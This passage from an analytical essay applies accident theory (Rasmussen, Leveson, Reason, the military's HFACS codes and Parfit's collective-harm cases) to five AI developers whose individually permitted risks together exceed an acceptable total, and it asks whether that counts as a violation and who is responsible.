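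Even the choice of radio frequency began as a precaution. The helicopters lacked the fighters' new jam-resistant radios, so they stayed on the frequency for aircraft outside the zone. But the fighters had no orders to switch their radios to a mode that the helicopters could receive, so the two groups couldn't have talked even on the same frequency.

On the day of the accident, the helicopters flew deep into the zone. The F-15 pilots, who had heard repeatedly that no friendly helicopters would be there, picked up two slow aircraft on radar. They sent an electronic query, but the helicopters were transmitting the identification code for aircraft outside the zone. The lead pilot then flew past to look at them. The Black Hawks carried extra fuel tanks, which made them resemble the Russian-built helicopters that Iraq used, and the pilots' training pictures had never shown a Black Hawk with those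 tanks. The lead pilot identified the aircraft as Iraqi, and each fighter shot one down.

The operation had run for more than three years without an accident, so these practices seemed to work. There had been warnings, though. Six months before the shootdown, helicopter pilots had complained that fighters were locking radar onto their aircraft too often. A week before it, the fighter group held a safety meeting about a series of close calls.

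The task force commander believed, with some reason, that coordination was good. He often rode in the helicopters and thought the AWACS was tracking them well. He also flew F-16s and saw the helicopters' schedules at F-16 briefings, so he assumed that every squadron received them. But the head of the F-16 squadron had made a special effort to get the schedules because his pilots sometimes flew low. The head of the F-15 squadron, whose pilots flew higher, hadn't asked for them.

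Leveson and Snook disagree about why the helicopters stayed with the wrong controller. Snook blames a broken computer terminal, which forced the two controllers to sit apart. Leveson and colleagues reply that controllers normally kept the helicopters even when seated together. The disagreement matters for prevention because a new terminal would not change an established habit.

As at Zeebrugge, some people broke rules that applied to them. The lead F-15 pilot had to report an unidentified aircraft to an officer aboard the AWACS and wait for approval before firing, and he did neither. His wingman fired without having identified the helicopters himself. Two experienced officers were aboard the AWACS to guide its new crew, but one was on a break and the other was napping. Practical drift explains why so few safeguards were left when these people failed.

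### Safety as a constraint on the whole system

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed these ideas into a general theory of accidents. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, which she wrote with Dulac and colleagues, starts from the difference between reliability and safety. A part is reliable if it does what its specification requires. Engineers can test a valve to find out whether it is reliable, but they can't find out whether a nuclear plant is safe by testing each part separately, because safety depends on how all the parts work together.

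NASA's *Mars Polar Lander* crashed although all of its parts worked as specified. When the legs unfolded during the descent, they produced a brief false signal, which was normal for legs of that kind. The software treated the signal as a landing and switched off the engines, as programmed. The designers had overlooked how the legs and the software would interact.

Safety can be described as a constraint, meaning a condition that the whole system must always satisfy. In air traffic control, for example, aircraft must stay a minimum distance apart. No pilot can ensure this alone, because the distance depends on both aircraft. In the five-developer example, the constraint is that total risk must stay at or below 2% a year.

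Leveson uses the term "control structure" for the regulators, managers, rules and feedback that keep a system within its safety limits. Each level sends instructions to the level below and receives reports on whether those instructions are working. For example, a regulator sets standards for a company, and the company's managers turn them into procedures and budgets. Test results and incident reports go back up. Each participant enforces part of the safety constraint, and together they should enforce all of it.

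Anyone who controls something also needs an accurate idea of its current state, which Leveson calls a process model. The task force commander's process model was wrong because he generalized from the F-16 squadron. When two people share control, each may assume that the other is dealing with a problem.

On this theory, an accident happens when the control structure fails to enforce a constraint, whether or not a part breaks. Perhaps nobody imposed the constraint, or somebody imposed it but received no feedback, or the control structure worked and then decayed. In the shootdown, the constraint was that fighters must not fire on friendly aircraft. The fighters and the helicopters had separate chains of command that met only near the top, so the people close enough to notice the problem had little authority over the other side.

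Leveson and colleagues also explain when it is safe to leave a decision to one participant. On an aircraft carrier, even the most junior sailor can call off a landing without knowing what is happening elsewhere, because calling it off is almost always safe. At busy airports, however, pilots who broke off a landing have come dangerously close to aircraft taking off from a crossing runway. Pilots can't see that danger from the cockpit, so airports have to remove it by changing their procedures or runways.

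If one AI developer paused and the other four carried on as before, the total risk would fall, as it does when a landing on a carrier is called off. But if Anthropic is right that careless rivals could take the lead when a careful company pauses, the pause is closer to the airport case, and the developer can't tell from its own position whether the total risk will rise or fall.

### Who controls total risk in frontier AI

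We can draw a control structure for AI in the same way. The table lists its levels from top to bottom. It is based on public laws and policies, so it leaves out any private arrangements.

| Controller | What it can control | What feedback it gets | Does it enforce a limit on total risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislatures and governments | The duties of regulators and companies | Public reports, expert advice, news of incidents | No; none has set one |
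| Regulators, such as those in the EU and California | Whether each company meets its legal duties | Documents and incident reports from each company | No |
| Industry bodies, such as the Frontier Model Forum | Common practices that members agree to | What members choose to share | No |
| Outside evaluators, such as METR | Very little; they can test, advise and publish | Access that each developer grants | No |
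| A developer's board and executives | Their own company's policy and releases | Their own staff's assessments; limited information about rivals | No |
| A developer's safety and engineering teams | Tests and safeguards for their own models | Test results for those models | No |

In Leveson's terms, each developer in this structure enforces its own constraint, but the constraint on the whole system has no controller. Nobody enforces a limit on total risk or regularly receives a measurement of it.

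Regulators come closest to being able to fill the gap, because they receive documents from several companies. Outside evaluators may also learn about several companies, but have little power to act on what they learn. Anthropic has promised to report high industry-wide risk, but those reports would be feedback from one competitor, and nobody would have to act on them.

Giving a regulator a 2% limit wouldn't be enough. Rasmussen warned that no control system can work better than the measurements it receives. The regulator couldn't work out the total risk from ratings such as "low".

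Detailed rules are also slow to write. Rasmussen reported that American regulators typically took six to ten years to produce an adequate set, far longer than Anthropic took to publish nine versions of its policy. He described a general shift towards laws that state a goal and leave companies to work out the details. Such laws can keep up with new technology more easily, but if the goal applies to each company separately, nobody has to consider the total risk.

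### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The ferry company owned the ship, employed the captain and decided the route. The task force commander had authority over both fighters and helicopters. The *Mars Polar Lander* had a team responsible for the whole design. Each of them could have enforced the constraint if they had understood the danger. The five AI developers have no common owner or commander, and no regulator limits their total risk. Better information would not help, because nobody has authority over the total.

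Rasmussen's account of the whole shipping industry is a closer match. Drawing on supertanker and ferry accidents, he described how a poor market in the 1980s weakened the organizations that were supposed to control shipowners. Competition made insurers and national authorities ineffective. Owners influenced the societies that certify ships as seaworthy, and the owners and societies together failed to keep lawmakers properly informed. Having a regulator therefore does not guarantee control, particularly when countries or certifiers compete for the companies they oversee.

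Even so, governments could act once they saw the problem. BTW Media reports that after Zeebrugge, British rules required ferries to close their doors at the berth and crews to confirm it, and that international rules later made companies' safety management open to audit. These rules reduce the danger on each ferry without limiting the total danger from all ferries. Few people would want a limit on the total, because one capsize doesn't threaten people on other ships, whereas a catastrophe caused by one AI developer could harm everyone.

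The contributions also combine differently at Zeebrugge than in the five-developer example. At Zeebrugge, the low bow, open doors and reduced stability worked together, and removing one might have saved the ship. In the five-developer example, any developer can cause the catastrophe alone, and each additional developer adds another chance of it happening. Rasmussen's diagram of interacting decisions is more like the case in which an attacker combines two companies' models to do what neither could do alone. Leveson's theory covers both cases, because a constraint on the whole system can fail through interactions or because separate risks add up.

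Perhaps the most important difference is what the participants know. Rasmussen thought the most promising remedy was to make the boundaries of safe operation visible and let people learn to work near them. That should help a ferry manager who doesn't realize that a new route makes the ship less safe. But a visible boundary prevents accidents only if someone has both the power and a reason to stay inside it, and the five developers could all know that the total risk was too high and still decline to cut their own because of competitive pressure.

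These theories also have the advantage of hindsight. Once two helicopters are down, investigators can see which of many small adaptations mattered. Picking them out beforehand is much harder, and there has been no AI catastrophe to work back from. Leveson and colleagues have tried using the method in advance, including on NASA's plans to return people to the Moon. They found that rushing development would cause so much extra rework that it would shorten the schedule by less than 2%, and that it would make the design much less safe. That result came from a model of one agency's program, whereas a similar analysis of competing AI companies would need information that they keep from each other.

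### Does a systems account excuse everyone?

Some critics object that explanations of this kind leave no one responsible. According to an Air Force official whom GAO cited, investigators found more than 130 mistakes behind the Black Hawk shootdown, so anyone who made one can point to the others. The senior director of the AWACS controllers argued at his court martial that he wasn't responsible because his radar screen did not identify the helicopters as friendly. US Deadly Events' *1994 — April 14, Two USAF F-15s Shoot down 2 USA Black Hawks* includes a June 1995 New York Times headline about the acquittal of an Air Force officer.

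Explaining an act is different from excusing it. In their paper on the shootdown, Leveson and colleagues say they want to understand what could prevent another accident, and that their model is not meant to determine blame. We can understand why the lead pilot expected no friendly helicopters and still hold him to the rule requiring him to report what he saw before firing. Looking at the whole system can also bring more people under scrutiny. Several people at the command level received official reprimands after the shootdown, and the Zeebrugge inquiry blamed both the crew and the company.

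This reply works well for these accidents because somebody had a duty to enforce the constraint, even if others shared the fault. It is less satisfying for five developers who have each kept to their own limit, since a complete explanation of the excess risk might not include anyone who failed in a duty. Whether anyone is to blame then depends on whether they had a duty to do more, a moral question that an analysis of the control structure can't settle.

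Keeping explanation separate from punishment is also practical, because the threat of punishment can change what people report. Leveson and colleagues found that the F-15 pilots' accounts immediately after the shootdown differed significantly from those they gave a week later, when they faced a possible court martial. A developer that expects its risk report to be used as evidence against it has a similar reason to be less frank, and a regulator trying to estimate total risk would depend on those reports.

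## Whether organizational or systemic violation describes the case

Total risk can become too high when nobody in the control structure is in charge of it, but that doesn't settle whether the result is an organizational or a systemic violation. An organizational violation is a breach by a company, and a systemic violation is a breach involving the whole system. Neither term fits the five-developer example as it stands, because each developer runs the 1% risk its policy permits and nobody has set a limit on the total. "Systemic violation" becomes more accurate once somebody sets such a limit, although it may still be hard to name a company that broke a rule.

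### Following a rule that is wrong for the situation

Following a rule that is inappropriate for the situation can cause harm, and Reason called this behavior mistaken compliance, or "mispliance". It is one of twelve varieties of rule-related behavior in *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour*, which starts from the premise that neither following rules nor breaking them is good in itself. Five of the varieties arise where the rule is good, five (including mispliance) where it is bad, and two where there is no rule.

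Reason's example is the explosion on the Piper Alpha oil and gas platform on 6 July 1988. The emergency procedures told everyone to gather near the top of the platform, in the galley area. More than an hour after the first explosion, a fireball hit it directly, and most of the people who had followed the procedures died. The survivors included divers who had ignored the procedures, climbed down to the bottom of the platform and used a rope and a ladder to reach a rescue boat. Reason calls what the divers did a correct violation.

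In the nuclear industry, according to the same chapter, nearly 70% of human performance problems could be traced to procedures that were wrong, unworkable, out of date, impossible to find or never written. Policies may also be to blame in collective overshoot, since the five developers followed theirs and the outcome was still bad.

The procedure on Piper Alpha required people to go to the galley, so nobody could both obey it and climb down with the divers. A policy that limits a developer to 1% risk, however, doesn't require it to run that much, and a developer that ran 0.4% would still comply. So although the policy explains why the developer broke no rule, it doesn't explain why the developer took as much risk as it did.

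The procedure on Piper Alpha also endangered each person who followed it, and any one of them might have survived by ignoring it. The 1% limit, by contrast, would keep the total within 2% if there were only two developers. With five, no developer can bring the total within 2% by being stricter alone. The five policies together can therefore permit too much risk even if none of them is defective.

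One could fairly criticize a limit that ignores a developer's four rivals as wrong for the developer's situation, since the rivals are part of it. But "mispliance" also implies that the people complying were mistaken, and the developers in the puzzle may know exactly what the total risk is.

Reason has another category for people who follow a rule they know is bad because breaking any rule makes them uncomfortable. He compares them to officials who won't do more than their "job's worth". A developer that knows the total risk is too high and points to its own policy partly resembles these officials. But the developer wrote its own rule and could be stricter without breaking it, while the officials are afraid to depart from a rule someone else wrote.

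The closest thing in Reason's scheme to a collective effect is malicious compliance, or working to rule. British train crews in a dispute would take every break and rest period they were due. Each crew obeyed the rules, and by the end of the day trains were scattered all over the country. So Reason recognized that perfect compliance by many people can disrupt a whole system. But the crews coordinated to cause the disruption, whereas none of the five developers wants the total risk to be too high.

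The two remaining varieties apply where no rule exists. Reason calls it correct improvisation when people find a good solution that no procedure covers, and mistaken improvisation when they try and fail. If the five developers had met to find a way to keep the total risk within 2% and chosen a scheme that didn't work, that would have been mistaken improvisation. In the example, nobody has tried, so neither variety applies. Reason built his scheme to describe people doing a job, so this isn't a serious flaw. *Organizational controls and safety* (Reason, Parker and Lawton, 1998) likewise discusses rules as a way to restrict what individuals do.

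### What an organizational violation requires

An organizational violation is a breach, attributable to an organization as such, of a rule that binds it. Three conditions must hold:

- **The organization is an agent.** It has goals, a settled way of making decisions and the means to carry them out.
- **A rule binds it.** The rule may be a law, a contract or a policy the organization has adopted for itself.
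- **The breach results from its own decisions.** An employee who breaks a rule against the company's wishes has committed a violation, but the company may not have.

The reviewers who sign a release checklist without opening the test logs show why the last condition matters. If their managers don't know, this is a routine violation by the reviewers. If a manager knows and lets it continue, the manager has also committed a violation. If the company's leadership knows that the policy requires a real review and approves a schedule that leaves no time for one, the violation is organizational.

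An organizational error is different because it is unintended. Suppose a company means to keep its risk at 1%, but two teams each assume that the other has protected the model's weights, and the actual risk is 3%. The company might also carry out its plan perfectly and find that the plan was wrong, for instance because it relied on a filter that attackers could easily avoid.

A company's own policy is a weak rule, but it binds the company until the company changes it. The Midas Project's disputed claim about OpenAI's coding model is an allegation of organizational violation because it concerns such a rule.

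### Where the military's accident codes put organizations

The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), the best-known scheme for coding human factors in accidents, has no category for a violation by an organization as such. Wiegmann and Shappell's *A Human Error Approach to Aviation Accident Analysis* describes the system, which they based on Reason's work and originally developed for the US Navy and Marine Corps. They wanted to give investigators, many of them pilots with no training in psychology, a practical way to look for causes beyond the crew.

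The US armed services later agreed on a common version. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Policy on the Collection and Analysis of Mishap Human Factors Data* (2005) contains the agreement, together with the edition of the codes from 2014. Investigators start with the act closest to the accident and work back through the conditions that affected the person, then supervision, and finally the organization. The word "violation" appears as a category in two of these four tiers:

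| Tier | What investigators look for | Example at an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Acts | Errors and violations by the people doing the work | An engineer skips a required test |
| Preconditions | Fatigue, distraction, poor equipment, poor teamwork | The engineer has worked all night |
| Supervision | Poor oversight or planning, and violations by supervisors | A manager tells the engineer to skip the test |
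| Organizational influences | Funding, staffing, culture, policies and doctrine | The company gives the testing team too few people |

A supervisory violation is a supervisor's willful disregard of existing rules. Examples include failing to enforce a rule, letting an unwritten policy become the standard, ordering someone to break a regulation and letting an unqualified person do a job. This is narrower than an organizational violation, which could result from a decision by a whole board rather than a single supervisor.

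In the organizational tier, one code covers a doctrine that is "flawed or accepts unnecessary risk", and another covers a program whose risks the organization didn't assess properly. An investigator could apply the first to a developer whose policy permits a 1% risk when it could easily manage 0.4%. But the scheme treats a flawed doctrine as an influence on what people do rather than a violation. That seems right, because a company can have a bad policy without breaking a rule.

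The same document also quotes a much broader definition of error, from Senders and Moray. It counts an action as an error if the person didn't intend it, if it was undesirable according to some rules or an outside observer, or if it contributed to a system "going outside its acceptable limits". In collective overshoot, every developer contributes to that outcome, so all five have made an error on this definition.

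The definition is too broad. A developer that runs a risk of 0.01% still adds to the total, so it would be in error however careful it was. The definition also removes the difference between errors and violations, because a deliberate breach can push a system outside its limits just as an accident can. The coding scheme doesn't rely on this definition when sorting acts. It classes unintended acts as errors and deliberate ones as violations, as Reason's work does.

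### Why an industry is not an organization

Treating the industry as one organization might avoid the difficulty. The five developers together produce the excess risk, so perhaps they committed the violation as a group.

A company can act against the wishes of some of its members. Its board can vote to delay a model even if two directors object, and staff who wanted to release it have to wait. The five developers have no such procedure. If four of them want to delay and the fifth doesn't, the fifth releases its model. An industry body may help them agree on common practices, but unless it can bind members that disagree, it doesn't make them a single agent.

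When people say that "the industry decided" to build more powerful systems, they usually mean that several companies separately made the same decision. This wording is generally harmless, but it causes confusion when we try to identify which rule the industry broke and who could have decided to follow it.

The example would be an organizational violation if a single corporation owned all five laboratories, its policy limited their total risk to 2%, and its directors knew that each laboratory ran a risk of 1% but did nothing. The models, the risks and the total would be the same, but the corporation could decide for all five laboratories and would have a rule about their total. The five independent developers have no shared decision-maker and no such rule. Merging them would make it easier to say who had committed the violation, but it would not necessarily make anyone safer.

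### Three meanings of systemic violation

The term "systemic violation" doesn't require treating an industry as an organization, but it has no settled definition. It could mean that rule-breaking is widespread, that the system induces people to break rules, or that the system as a whole has exceeded a limit.

The European Union's AI Act uses "systemic" differently, to describe how far a harm could reach. It defines "systemic risk" as a large-scale risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models, such as serious harm to public health or security. A single model can pose such a risk even if its developer meets every duty the Act imposes. A developer's 1% risk of catastrophe might well qualify, whether or not the developer has rivals.

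The meaning of "systemic violation" with the best support in existing practice is a widespread violation. The 2014 military codes include a routine or widespread violation, where the breach of a procedure or policy is "systemic in a unit/setting". Leaders may approve of the breach, and punishment is rare. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD HFACS 8.0 Guide* (2023) keeps the category but calls it a "known deviation" and adds the phrase "normalization of deviance". In such a violation, a whole unit has come to accept a departure from a published standard.

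Reason's chapter shows how common informal practice can be. In a large petrochemical plant, 56% of operators and 51% of managers used unofficial instructions, known as "black books", that workers had written for themselves and passed on to newcomers. Some workers said they ignored the formal procedures because the job wouldn't get done if they followed them to the letter.

The five developers have all become used to a high risk, but they haven't normalized deviance, because they haven't deviated from a standard. The military code would fit well if their policies had allowed only a 0.4% risk and all five had drifted to 1% without any consequences.

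The term **system-induced violation** emphasizes why people break the rule. Vietnam Airlines' *Summary of consequences of safety behaviour* uses the heading "System Induced Intentional violations" for cases in which an employee can't do a job without breaking a rule and does the job anyway. The employee receives coaching on stopping the job and reporting the problem, and perhaps mild discipline. The employee's manager also receives coaching, so the airline doesn't treat the breach as the worker's problem alone.

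Reason calls this a double bind. The Chernobyl test plan required the operators to disconnect the emergency core cooling system, so they couldn't follow both the plan and the plant's safety rules. On the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, two officers had to supervise three operations in widely separated parts of the ship, although the crew had earlier taken industrial action over staffing.

Competition among AI developers could create a double bind. Suppose a developer has promised to limit its risk to 0.4%, but it can't keep up with its rivals without running a 1% risk, and its investors will leave if it falls behind. If it breaks its promise, the system has helped to induce the violation. The airline's answer is to stop the job and report the problem, and the equivalent for a developer is to pause. Pausing is harder for a developer because it could lose business to rivals, which a mechanic's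 employer doesn't usually risk when the mechanic stops a job.

In a double bind, the permitted actions don't include everything the job requires. In collective overshoot, they include too much, so competition within the system can push the total risk above 2% without causing any developer to violate its policy.

A systemic violation can mean a breach of a limit on the whole system. Suppose eight people weighing 80 kg each step into an elevator with a weight limit of 600 kg. Each could ride alone without breaking the rule, but together they weigh 640 kg. This meaning is the most useful for our purposes because it doesn't depend on finding a member of the group who exceeded an individual limit.

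A violation requires a limit, though. If the elevator's owner never posted one, the same eight people may be in just as much danger, since the strength of the cable doesn't depend on the sign. They have overloaded the elevator, but they haven't violated anything. Similarly, a total risk of 4.9% may be unacceptable whether or not a government has prohibited it. Leveson's constraints can be both safety requirements and rules, and an engineer can work out what a system must do to stay safe before anyone makes it a rule.

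The word "violation" fits imperfectly even when an overloaded elevator has a posted weight limit. A violation is deliberate, and an elevator full of strangers has no intentions as a group. Each of them might have believed there was room for one more. We could say that the limit was breached and then ask separately what each person knew. For five developers, that means asking whether they knew the total risk, whether they knew about the limit, and whether it required them to do anything.

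### Six versions of the five-developer example

We apply these concepts to six versions of the example, again with invented numbers. In all six, the acceptable total risk is 2% a year and the developers' risks are independent.

| Version | Mispliance? | Organizational violation? | Systemic violation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One developer knowingly runs 3%, and the other four keep to 1%. All five policies allow 1%, and the total is 6.8%. | No. The developer at fault ignored its rule. | Yes, by that developer. | No. One company's breach isn't widespread, and there is no limit on the total. |
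| All five habitually run 1%, although their policies allow 0.4%. The total is 4.9%. | No. None of them followed its rule. | Yes, by each of the five. | Yes, in the sense of widespread violation. It is also system-induced if competition made the policies unworkable. |
| All five comply with policies that allow 1%, and nobody has set a total limit. The total is 4.9%. | No. The policies permit the risk but don't require it. | No. Each developer kept to its rule. | No. There is no rule-breaking, widespread or induced, and no limit on the whole. |
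| A law limits the total to 2% but gives no developer a share. Each runs 1%, and the total is 4.9%. | No. Following the policy didn't require anyone to exceed the total. | Unclear. It depends on whom the law binds. | Yes, in the sense of a breached limit on the whole. |
| A regulator limits the total to 2% and gives each developer a share of 0.6%. All five use their full share, and the total is 3.0%. | Partly. Each follows a share that is wrong for the group, but could take less. | No, unless the developers also had a duty to check the total. | The limit on the whole is breached, but perhaps through the regulator's error. |
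| The five jointly promise to keep the total within 2%. Each knowingly stays at 1%, and the total is 4.9%. | No. Their promise was sound, and they broke it. | Yes, if the promise binds each developer to do its part. | Yes, in the sense of a breached limit on the whole. |

The total risk is 4.9% in four of these versions, but the classification depends on the developers' policies, any law that applies to them and any agreement they have signed.

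#### A total limit without shares

The version with a total limit but no individual shares is the hardest to classify. Suppose a law requires only that the combined yearly risk of a catastrophe from all developers stay within 2%. One could read this as a target for the government, which the government has missed without any developer breaking a rule. One could also read it as binding every developer to the total, which would put all five in breach. On that reading, a company that ran a risk of only 0.1% would also be in breach if four careless rivals pushed the total over 2%.

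Another possibility is to blame whoever took the total over the limit. The first two developers, each adding a 1% risk, bring the total to 1.99%, which is within the limit. The third brings it to almost 3%, so the third, fourth and fifth would be in breach. This gives a definite answer, but it means that the third developer breaks the law by doing exactly what the first two did. It also gives companies a reason to release early, before others use up the available risk.

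The law could reasonably adopt any of these readings, but unless it chooses one, people can't be expected to agree on which company committed a violation. The term "systemic violation" is useful here because it lets us report that the limit was exceeded without claiming to know who was responsible for keeping it.

#### Shares that add up to too much

With shares of 0.6%, each developer has done what the regulator told it to do. Perhaps there were only three developers when the regulator set the shares, making a total of about 1.8%, which is within the limit. Two more then entered the market, the regulator gave them the same share, and nobody recalculated the total.

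In that case the regulator made a mistake in the ordinary sense, because it meant to keep the total within 2% but its plan was wrong for that goal. If it knew the shares were too generous and was itself legally bound by the limit, it committed a violation instead. Either way, inspecting the developers more often would only confirm that they were staying within their shares.

Mispliance also comes closest to fitting in this version. An outside authority has issued the rule, people rely on it, and the rule is wrong for the situation. But a developer can follow the rule and still run less risk than its share allows, while the workers on Piper Alpha had no safer way to follow an order to go to the galley.

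#### A joint promise

A joint promise changes the case most because it gives the developers themselves a rule about the total risk. Each developer knows that the total is 4.9% and that it promised with the others to keep the total within 2%. If they carry on, they deliberately depart from a rule they accepted.

Whether every developer is in breach depends partly on what each does next. Suppose one developer cuts its risk to 0.4%, an equal share of the limit, and urges the others to follow, but they refuse. The total falls only to 4.3%, so the promise is still broken, but the developer that made the cut has a good argument that it kept its part of the promise. This would be harder to judge if the promise hadn't set each developer's share, because the others could claim they had expected someone else to cut more.

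It also matters that the promise concerns total risk. The promises made at Seoul covered only each company's own models and systems, so five developers could all keep promises like those and still be in collective overshoot.

### Whether a violation needs a rule

In the original example, all five developers follow their own policies and there is no limit on the total risk, so "systemic violation" is at best a metaphor. The excess risk is like a violation in that it is bad and somebody should have prevented it.

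Each developer may have violated a moral rule, since companies shouldn't impose serious risks on people who haven't agreed to them, even if no law forbids it. But that violation would consist in what each developer does to other people. Anyone making this argument would have to show that running a 1% risk is wrong in a world with these four rivals, and calling the violation "systemic" doesn't show that. A moral objection also doesn't establish a violation in the sense safety specialists use, which requires an investigator to identify a rule or procedure that was breached.

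A practical defense of the word "violation" is that it is strong, and people respond to it more readily than to "collective overshoot". But they may respond in the wrong way. Mascini (2005) notes that after a disaster, political leaders often propose more inspections and heavier penalties, as President Clinton did after the loss of a TWA Boeing 747 in 1996. Inspectors who visited the five developers would find them in full compliance. A company accused of a violation could also publish records showing that it had fully followed its policy, which would leave the impression that there was no problem.

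The Naval Safety Command's *Policy on the Collection and Analysis of Mishap Human Factors Data* offers a sensible test. It tells investigators to write an evidence-based supporting statement for every code they choose. If they find this difficult, the code probably doesn't apply or they need to look at the evidence again. The policy also warns against stretching a code in a way that amounts to "calling a horse a zebra". To support the label "systemic violation", an investigator would need to name the limit, the body that set it and the parties it binds, none of which can be named in the original example.

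### Whether to call it a gap in regulation

It is more accurate to say that regulation has a gap. The military codes treat missing rules in roughly this way. They list failure to provide appropriate policy as a failure of supervision, and the definition includes cases where a lack of policy led to the unsafe situation. Under the current guidance, investigators also ask whether a lack of effective written standards influenced what people did. They can therefore count a missing rule as a cause of an accident without classifying the people who lacked it as violators.

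The comparison is imperfect because a military unit has a supervisor whose job is to supply the missing policy, and it isn't obvious that anyone has that job for total AI risk. The phrase also suggests an oversight, but a government might have considered a limit on total risk and rejected it, leaving the gap on purpose. Developers could fill the gap without regulation by jointly promising to keep to a limit.

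A gap in regulation also differs from collective overshoot. The gap is a missing rule, and the overshoot is excess total risk among developers that comply. If five developers each ran a risk of 0.1%, the total would be about 0.5%, well within the acceptable 2%, even if no rule limited it. If a regulator allowed each developer 0.6% and all five used their full share, the total would be about 3%, which is too high despite the rule.

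Both descriptions are correct for the original example, and neither implies that a developer broke a rule it never had. But if a regulator set binding shares of 0.4%, a developer that knowingly stayed at 1% would be committing an ordinary organizational violation, even if its models, safeguards and policy had not changed.

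## Who is responsible when each contribution was permitted

If regulation has a gap, no developer in the five-developer example has broken a rule, but the people at risk may still want to know whom to blame. One could argue that there is nobody to blame:

(1) Each developer kept every rule that applied to it.

(2) Whoever keeps every applicable rule does no wrong.

(3) If no member of a group does wrong, there has been no wrong.

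(4) So there was no wrong when the five developers created a total risk of 4.9%.

The conclusion follows only if "rule" means the same thing in (1) and (2). In the example, we assume (1) only for written rules, such as laws and company policies. If "rule" also covered moral rules, (2) would be hard to deny, but we could no longer assume (1), because the dispute is about whether the developers met their moral obligations. So the argument has to be about written rules, in which case (2) is false and (3) is doubtful.

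### Rules written by the party they bind

Suppose a road past a school has no speed limit, and a driver sets himself a limit of 120 km/h. If he hits a child at 115, nobody would accept his limit as a defense. Following a rule normally counts in a driver's favor because someone with authority and little at stake has weighed the driver's convenience against other people's safety. A developer that writes its own safety policy weighs its own benefits against risks to people who had no say.

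A developer has a better defense if the rule it followed came from outside. If a regulator had given each developer a share of 0.6%, a developer that stayed within it could reasonably say that adding up the shares was the regulator's job. That defense would be weaker if the developer knew the five shares totaled 3% and said nothing.

In negligence law, (2) doesn't hold either. Liability depends on whether someone took reasonable care, and a court decides what was reasonable. In the *T. J. Hooper* case of 1932, a US appeals court held the owners of two tugboats responsible for barges lost in a storm, because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tug companies supplied radios at the time, but the court held that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution.

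### Parfit's harmless torturers

A developer might reply that its own share of the risk is too small to be wrong. The philosopher Derek Parfit tested this kind of reply with an imaginary case in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A thousand torturers each used to inflict severe pain on a different victim by turning a switch a thousand times. Now each presses a button that turns the switch once for each of the thousand victims. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer makes any victim's pain perceptibly worse. If imperceptible effects couldn't make an act wrong, none of the torturers would be doing anything wrong, which is absurd.

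Parfit argued that even an act that harms nobody by itself can be wrong if it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm. He added that each torturer acts wrongly if he knows what they do together and believes that enough of the others will take part.

He also described fishermen on a large lake who each catch as much as they can. Each one reduces the total catch by more than he gains, but the loss to any other fisherman is trivial, so they all think it can be ignored. They never do anything they believe to be wrong, but after a few seasons they can't feed their children. In *Parfit and Mistakes in Moral Mathematics*, Shrader-Frechette (1987) raises a similar question about the Chernobyl explosion and the Bhopal gas leak, which allegedly did slight and imperceptible harm to many people besides those they killed or made ill.

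Parfit continued to think the torturers acted wrongly, but he later changed his explanation of why. In *What We Together Do* (1988), a rough and unfinished draft, he argued that we never need to appeal to what a group does together. Each torturer adds a tiny amount of real pain to each of a thousand people, so his act alone causes a great deal of suffering. On this view, he would be acting just as wrongly if he were the only torturer and lightning had half-primed the machines.

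For most of the risk in the five-developer example, it makes no difference which explanation is right, because each developer belongs to a group that creates too much risk and also adds a lot of risk by itself.

### Whether one developer's share makes a difference

A developer that adds a 1% chance of catastrophe makes a much larger difference than a torturer who turns a switch once. Parfit thought that a nuclear engineer should worry about a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people, which amounts to one expected death. If the catastrophe in our example would also kill a million people, the fifth developer raises the total risk by 0.96 percentage points, or about 9,600 expected deaths a year. The claim that one developer's share makes no difference is therefore false for accidents and loss of control, where each developer's system can fail by itself.

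Whether a risk is acceptable depends partly on what people get in return. This helps answer a harder objection, which is that the first developer's 1% was acceptable because it kept the total within 2%, and the fifth developer does the same thing. The first developer's models might bring medical advances that nobody else can offer. If the fifth developer's models do much the same work as the other four, that developer adds nearly as much risk as the first did and much less benefit. A developer that counts only the risk it adds to what rivals already pose should count its benefits the same way.

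The argument is stronger for misuse, such as when two companies' models could each help the same group make a deadly pathogen. Parfit discussed two gunmen who shoot the same person at the same moment, when either shot alone would have killed. Neither makes the outcome worse, given what the other does. In 1984 he concluded that both act wrongly because they kill the victim together. In the 1988 draft, he held that they act wrongly together, but that neither acts wrongly individually in the sense of "wrong" that depends only on the facts. Whether a gunman deserves blame depends on what he believed, why he fired and whether the two had agreed to shoot.

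Even so, a company has little excuse for releasing its model just because a rival probably will. If there is a 90% chance that the rival will release anyway, there is a 10% chance that this company alone makes the attack possible. Its contribution would be negligible only if the rival were almost certain to release.

The excuse is better when the rival has already acted irreversibly, for instance by publishing its model's weights. Parfit compared two cases in which X gives someone a fatal poison and Y kills the victim painlessly before the poison takes effect. In the first, Y would have killed the victim anyway, and both act wrongly. In the second, Y acts only because the victim is already doomed and the killing is the only way to save another person's life, so X is the real murderer and Y does what he ought to do.

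By analogy, a company that relaxes its safeguards after a rival's release has a good excuse only if it would otherwise have kept them and relaxing them does some real good. Outsiders can't easily check what a company would have done, so a commitment published before the rival's release is better evidence than an explanation written afterwards. The excuse also doesn't cover people who would never have found or used the rival's model.

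### Whether a group can do wrong when no member does

Even if every developer had a good excuse, (3) might still be false. Parfit's 1988 draft includes a case in which two people who can't communicate must each choose A or B. The best outcome is for both to choose B, the second-best is for both to choose A, and a mismatch is bad. If both choose A, each has done the best they could given the other's choice, yet together they could have done better. Parfit says that each acts rightly but together they act wrongly. He compares this to people who are each weak but strong together.

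He didn't think this made the pair blameworthy, because in his view only individuals deserve blame. A defender of the developers could therefore replace (3) with the weaker premise that if no member deserves blame, nobody does. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility* describes a long dispute over this premise, in which some philosophers hold that groups such as corporations can be responsible independently of their members. Even with the weaker premise, the argument would fail unless every developer were blameless, and following its own policy doesn't guarantee that a developer is.

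#### Groups that should have organized

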